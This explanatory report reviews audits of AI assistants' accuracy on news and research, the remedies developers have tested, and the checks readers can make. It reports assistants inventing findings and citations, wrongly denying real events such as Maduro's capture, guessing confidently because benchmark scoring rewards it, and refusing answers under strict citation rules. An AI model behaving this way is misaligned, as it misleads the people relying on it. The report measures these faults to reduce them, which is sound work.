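Rankings of products have the same problem. Gemini came last in the EBU study and first in the one by Suzgun and colleagues, although both drew on public broadcasters' news. The second study used a newer Gemini model and scored accuracy only by the option chosen, so sourcing faults, which made up nearly all of Gemini's deficit in the EBU study, could not lower its score. Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, which may have given Gemini a slight advantage. Comparing assistants within one audit is safer, because they answer the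 same questions and are graded by the same graders.

### Errors that the audits miss

None of the headline figures measures false absence claims. In the EBU study, an assistant that wrongly said no coverage existed could lose marks for accuracy or sourcing, but the scores didn't separate this error from others. Multiple-choice tests can't detect it because every option implies that an answer exists. The Tow Center's design would be the best for measuring it, because each excerpt had a known source that Google could find. A future version could count answers in which the assistant denies that the article exists separately from those in which it names the wrong article or says it couldn't find one.

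Audits that use only false claims, such as the NPR test, can't show how often an assistant rejects true ones. Full Fact's trial included some genuine footage, so it could show Gemini rejecting the market fire, but it doesn't give a rate for such rejections. Date disbelief is equally hard to detect in these results because Suzgun and colleagues put the date in every question. Many real users would not do this, and including the date probably made the models less likely to get the year wrong.

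Audits cover omission slightly better. For the EBU's context criterion, journalists judged whether each answer gave a non-expert enough information and the relevant perspectives, and they found a significant problem in 14% of answers. They relied on their own knowledge of the story, not a list of facts fixed in advance, so they could overlook something that neither they nor the assistant had thought of.

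*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a newer benchmark from Full Fact, put the same 22 questions to several chatbots every day for ten weeks and compared the replies with Full Fact's own benchmark answers. One of its five criteria, factuality, includes whether a response represents the evidence base correctly. Several models described rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere, which could lead someone to miss a benefit they are entitled to. The models also presented old policies and figures as current. However, they answered many questions reliably, and none repeated the main piece of misinformation behind the more sensitive topics. Twenty-two questions are too few to estimate a general error rate, even when they are asked repeatedly.

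### Objections to the audits

**The graders have an interest in the result.** Broadcasters compete with assistants for readers, and the EBU report calls for more control over how AI companies use news content and for regulators to consider intervening. A journalist who resents the assistants might call a fault significant when a neutral reader would not. The gap between 81% and 45% shows how much the result depends on that threshold.

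But general hostility can't easily explain why the same journalists found significant sourcing issues in 72% of Gemini's answers and 15% of Copilot's. The report also includes the improvement between the BBC's two rounds, which doesn't suit the broadcasters. And journalists are well placed to notice when an assistant misreports their own articles. The ranking on sourcing is therefore more convincing than the 45%. If outsiders regraded a random sample of the answers without knowing which assistant wrote them, their grades would show how much the threshold matters. Just Facts and Forum AI also have interests in the results, as do the companies that dispute them.

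The EBU's questions began with an unusual request, such as "Use DW sources where possible", which seems to have caused some of the faults. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked who the pope was, ChatGPT cited the Wikipedia article about Yle. Gemini reported a joke about Musk's salute as fact. The joke came from a satirical segment, which Gemini might not have used if the prompt hadn't asked for Radio France sources. The broadcasters could have tested the effect of these requests by asking a few questions both with and without them.

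The objection that the prompts were unusual is weaker when applied to accuracy. Being asked to use a particular source does not explain why an assistant would name a dead pope as the current one, and the questions came from the public. Unusual prompts can also make assistants look better than they are, as the multiple-choice format did in the test by Suzgun and colleagues.

OpenAI and Google both raised a version of this objection to Full Fact's test, which used the developer interface instead of the consumer apps. OpenAI added that the prompts contained links to social media posts rather than the images themselves, which is a serious objection if the model couldn't see the picture. Google reported that its website "consistently debunked" the same claims on a retest. But the retest took place after Full Fact had contacted the company, presumably when many of the fact-checks were already online,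 so it can't show how the website would have answered at the time of the original test.

**Nearly every model in the table has since been replaced.** The EBU tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the Tow Center tested Grok-2. The BBC's two rounds show some improvement. They are a better guide than The Next Web's claim that the Tow Center's numbers "have not improved", which relies on audits with different questions and definitions of an error. For newer models, the high scores in the study by Suzgun and colleagues suggest that assistants have become good at finding specific facts, while the Just Facts results suggest that their citations can still be very poor.

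Even the August 2026 results for ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 are weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, which Oh and colleagues tested on dated documents. An audit that takes months to grade and publish will often cover products that its readers can no longer use. Full Fact plans more reports over the next year. If it asks the same questions and records which model gave each answer, it could show whether a new release has fixed an old error.

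## Reducing the errors

Developers can change how an assistant searches, cites and learns, and readers can check what it tells them. Some remedies reduce one of the five errors but make another worse. The table gives one measured result for each error. The first comes from *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues, 2026), and the rest come from studies described earlier.

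| Error | Remedy | Measured effect | Study | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported or fabricated citations | Make the model quote the passage behind each claim | Score for finding the right passages rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 in the best case | Yeginbergen and colleagues | Omission, false absence claims |
| False absence claims | Explain when a "no" is justified and ask for step-by-step reasoning | Claude Haiku 4.5's unjustified "no" answers fell from 41% to 12% | Min and colleagues | Failure to say "no" when it is justified |
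| Dismissal of current sources | Replace the training answers that deal with dates | Date disbelief disappeared in one model | Google DeepMind | Acceptance of fakes, perhaps |
| Omission | Log the tool in to a library | Codex found 82 of 102 known articles instead of 42 | Al Kalbani and colleagues | Cost |
| Misstated strength | Tell the model to avoid inaccuracies | Generalized conclusions became more common with five of six models | Peters and Chin-Yee | The same error |

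Google DeepMind had to replace the answers because deleting them barely helped. The last remedy backfired, but a narrower instruction may work better. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) cites a study of six models and 100 articles in which adding guardrails to prompts could reduce one fault, reporting a correlation as a cause.

### Searching by default and stating the date

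An assistant that always searched would avoid answers like ChatGPT's "That didn't happen", but it would also run many unnecessary searches. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 questions have answers that changed after the training cutoff, and that the assistant already searches for 240 of those and none of the others. Searching every time would add 760 searches to catch the remaining 60 questions, or about 13 searches for each question caught. Every search adds a delay and a cost. Searching only when the answer could have changed reduces both, but the model then has to recognise such questions, including those that don't look like news. A search can also turn a right answer into a wrong one, as with the dragons and the cotton rat.

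Stating the current date in the system prompt takes almost no effort. It should make the model less likely to treat a 2026 document as fiction, although the model will still lack information about that year's events. The software has to insert the date in each new conversation. To measure the benefit, a developer could run the paired reports from the test of date disbelief with and without the current date in the prompt.

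Adding only the date to the prompt does little to reduce errors from outdated advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that the prompt also has to state when the advice lapsed. Someone has to maintain that information, which is much more work than inserting a date.

### Citing the exact passage

A citation that quotes the supporting passage lets a reader check a claim in seconds instead of searching a long page. In June 2026, Yeginbergen and colleagues tested a format called FullCite, in which the model follows each claim with the name of a document and a word-for-word extract from it. They compared three ways to get a model to do this:

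- A prompt asks for the format and nothing enforces it.
- Software restricts each word the model can produce, so the extract can contain only text from the document.
- The model writes freely, and software then replaces each slightly misquoted extract with the closest passage in the document.

The table shows results for the model Qwen3-8B on three sets of questions. In each pair, the first number is the score for citing the right passages and the second is for citing the right documents. Both are harmonic means of precision and recall, out of 100. The last row shows an older method that writes the whole answer and then looks for supporting sentences. It was run with a different small model.

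| Method | Wikipedia questions (ASQA) | Medical questions (BioASQ) | Experts' questions (ExpertQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 13 / 34 | 6 / 58 | 6 / 56 |
| Restricted writing | 55 / 75 | 17 / 43 | 27 / 66 |
| Correction afterwards | 62 / 81 | 24 / 49 | 28 / 54 |
| Answer first, then retrieve | 75 / 94 | 17 / 47 | 33 / 83 |

Enforcing the format helped Qwen find the right passages on every set, but it made the other model tested, Gemma-3-12B, worse at finding passages on the medical questions. Gemma's score fell from 29 to 21 with either method of enforcement. Yeginbergen and colleagues call FullCite the most balanced approach, although the older method beat it on both scores for two of the three sets. The older method's citations, however, may not show where a claim came from.

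The medical column also shows a loss of coverage. When the software enforced the format, Qwen found more of the right passages, but its score for citing the right documents fell from 58 to 49 or 43. Both models relied heavily on the documents that came first. On the medical questions, 81.8% of citations were to the first two of the five documents, compared with 40% if the models had used all five equally.

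Strict rules can also make an assistant refuse to answer. When a model failed to produce a valid citation after up to three retries, it replied, "Cannot answer using provided documents." On the Wikipedia questions, the retries failed around 40% of the time. The researchers suspect that many documents implied the answer without stating it. They had already removed about 350 of these questions because the evidence was not explicit enough, so an ordinary product would probably have this problem more often. A user could easily take this reply to mean that there is no evidence.

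The models also gave fewer correct yes-or-no answers. On the medical questions, the yes-or-no score fell from 82 with the prompt alone to 69 with correction afterwards and 64 with restricted writing. Yeginbergen and colleagues attribute the prompt's higher score to the models often leaving citations out of these answers. Missing citations make answers harder to check, but they don't explain why enforcing citations made the answers less accurate.

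Both models are small, so these effects may differ in size in current products. The refusals are a more general concern, because any system that deletes what it can't quote will lose evidence that is true but spread over several pages.

### Selecting evidence, checking claims and searching for the other side

An assistant can list its evidence before it writes, with the direction and strength of each item. If the list has 12 studies with an effect and 8 without, the assistant is less likely to mention only the 12. The *DRNoise* results suggest that collecting the evidence first helps a great deal, since GPT-5.4 resisted the false document much better when it had all the records from the start. The answer takes longer, because the assistant has to read everything before it writes. Shuffling the documents, or reading them in small batches, might reduce the assistant's preference for the first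 few.

A second pass can check every claim in a draft against its source. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 claims are unsupported and that the checker has the same error rates as the judge in the earlier example (a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90). If the assistant deletes every claim the checker flags, it removes 120 unsupported claims, but also 85 of the 850 supported ones (10%). The share of unsupported claims falls from 15% to about 4% (30 of the remaining 795).

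Those deletions may remove more claims from one side than the other. Suppose a draft correctly describes all 20 birdsong studies, 12 that found an effect and 8 that didn't. The checker wrongly deletes 5% of the claims about the first group and 30% of the claims about the second, because null results are often less plainly worded. On average, the answer would then mention about 11.4 studies that found an effect and 5.6 that didn't, so 67% of its studies would favour birdsong instead of 60%. It is safer, though slower and more expensive, to treat a flag as a reason to look for a better source or soften the wording, and to delete the claim only if that fails.

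A deliberate search for contrary evidence should help most when an agent has started with one-sided documents, but it could roughly double the number of searches and risks creating false balance. An assistant told to find one study on each side would cite one trial that found a benefit from tarrowleaf tea and one that didn't, even though seven of the eight trials found no benefit. The assistant should search for both sides but report how many studies it found on each. More searching also makes the assistant more likely to retrieve a misleading document, and in the tests by Zhu and colleagues, one such document was often enough to change a report's conclusion.

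### Rewarding admissions of uncertainty

A model that has learned to guess will often guess even when it has good search tools. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) traces the guessing to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns patterns in text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage.

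In the second stage, developers refine the model and measure it with benchmarks. Most of these give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed work this way. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because a model can still gain points by guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

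They propose telling the model, in each question, to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points. If the model has a probability c of being right, then

expected score = c − (1 − c) × t / (1 − t),

which is above zero only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

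Suppose a model has a 95% chance of being right on each of 60 questions and a 30% chance on each of another 40.

| What the model does | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Usual score | Score with t = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 69 | 31 | 0 | 69 | −24 |
| Declines the 40 hard questions | 57 | 3 | 40 | 57 | 48 |

Under the usual scoring, the model that makes ten times as many mistakes ranks higher. The argument about the incentive is convincing, but the paper doesn't train a model on the new scores, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Some evidence fits the argument. Search-R1 had no reward for answering "unknown" and almost never did so. According to *Behold Mythos!*, Claude Fable 5 ranked first for factual recall on the AA-Omniscience benchmark, but only 15th for admitting ignorance or declining instead of answering wrongly.

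The scheme makes a model less helpful in some cases. The cautious model in the table gives 28 fewer wrong answers but also 12 fewer correct ones, and some users would prefer the guesses. A model might also learn to say "there is no evidence" when it is uncertain, which the paired test of denials would reveal. The scheme suits questions with a single right answer much better than a description of 20 studies, which can be partly right. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that "correct", "incorrect" and "I don't know" don't cover every case.

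A model can hedge instead of declining to answer, but hedges are currently a poor guide to errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) tested how models word their answers when they aren't asked about confidence, and 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged ones 40.2%, so the questions were hard, and the lack of a hedge was little reassurance that an answer was right. Some questions left out information needed to answer them. The models answered 471 of these anyway, and in only 27 cases they first mentioned the gap or the assumption they had made.

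### What the system cards disclose

Developers publish system cards, which report tests of a new model's abilities and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of factual accuracy on real ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged a mistake by an earlier model. The test counted responses with any factual error and responses that repeated the flagged mistake. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol. Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor on the same type of test.

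OpenAI warns that these are unusually difficult cases, so the rates don't apply to ordinary use. The selection could also exaggerate progress. If two models were equally accurate but made different mistakes, a set of questions that the older one got wrong would make the newer one look better. Users can also flag only the errors they notice, so someone who asks about birdsong and is told of six positive studies is unlikely to report the eight that were left out.

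The card's most relevant test for false absence claims gives the model a task that would normally need a search, makes the search tool unavailable, and checks whether the final message mentions this. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an October update, includes both this test and the one using flagged conversations. Neither test covers a search that works but misses the evidence.

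The nearest measure of omission is HealthBench, a set of health conversations graded against a list of criteria. Longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria, so OpenAI deducts points for length. On the version for clinicians, the deduction lowered Astra's score from 68.2 to 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Testers who measure coverage could make the same deduction.

Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview reports separate tests for invented facts, invented facts in other languages, false premises and invented details about the user's input. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of that card, explains that the tests of invented facts ran without web search, so they can't show whether the model reports its search results faithfully. An automated audit of the model's behaviour also tracks "important omissions" and "disclaiming tool results". The second category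 might include rejecting genuine search results, but it doesn't test how models treat dates.

Anthropic's newer system cards add a little. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model was slightly more even-handed on political prompts than Claude Opus 5, but an assistant can treat two parties alike and still misstate the strength of the evidence on what they disagree about. The card for Claude Mythos 5.2 describes a biology exercise with expert teams in which the model kept "invoking literature with only shallow contextual relevance", as quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. This admission about citations is useful, but it doesn't include how often the problem occurred.

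Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports scores on two factuality benchmarks, SimpleQA Verified and FACTS. FACTS includes a test of whether answers stick to a supplied document, which is similar to checking a citation.

None of the tests above gives a rate for date disbelief or for misstated strength of evidence. They also don't show how often a product's citations support its claims, although outside researchers have measured this repeatedly.

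### What a reader can do

A reader can catch many of these errors with five steps:

1. Open the source behind the most important claim and find the passage that supports it.
2. Ask what evidence points the other way, and how much there is on each side.
3. If the assistant says that nothing exists, ask what it searched for and where.
4. If it denies a recent event, give it today's date and a link to a report.
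5. Start a new chat and repeat the question in neutral words.

The first step, opening the paper, is the most reliable because it doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty. In April 2026, Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a paper he had written, and Claude reported that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of what two community groups thought about environmental change. It didn't measure memory and contained no such figure. He noticed the error only because the paper was his, but anyone could have found it by opening the paper.

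Illingworth estimates that opening a source and checking a figure takes about two minutes, and reading around it perhaps ten. Checking all 20 citations in a long answer would take 40 minutes at two minutes each, so most people will check only the claims they plan to rely on. He also suggests asking the assistant to quote the exact sentence behind each claim. This helps only if the reader searches for that sentence in the source, since an assistant can invent a quotation too.

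The fifth step takes little effort but helps only a little, since Yun and colleagues found that wording had only a small effect. The step matters more if the user has been arguing with the assistant for a while.

The question about Nicolás Maduro's capture on 3 January 2026 is an example of which errors each step can help a reader find. Nobody seems to have tried all five steps that day, but published accounts cover much of what a reader would have found by trying them.

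| Step | What the accounts show | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Open the source | Perplexity stated that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" | The evidence was older than the event, so it couldn't support a denial |
| Ask for contrary evidence | The Associated Press had reported the American announcement that morning | The missing report, but only if the assistant searches |
| Ask what it searched | Perplexity's spokesperson later said that the system had treated the question as likely fraud and possibly used stale data | Perhaps nothing, since the assistant might not know this or might invent a search |
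| Give the date and a link | Four months later, a user complained that Copilot had dismissed links to news reports of the capture | Uncertain, since the assistant may reject the link |
| Repeat in neutral words | ChatGPT answered the same question correctly two days later, with no change of wording | An unstable answer, whether or not the wording caused it |

The first step reveals the problem without further help from the assistant. The fourth can resolve the question even if the assistant doesn't change its answer, because a reader who has found the Associated Press report already knows what happened.
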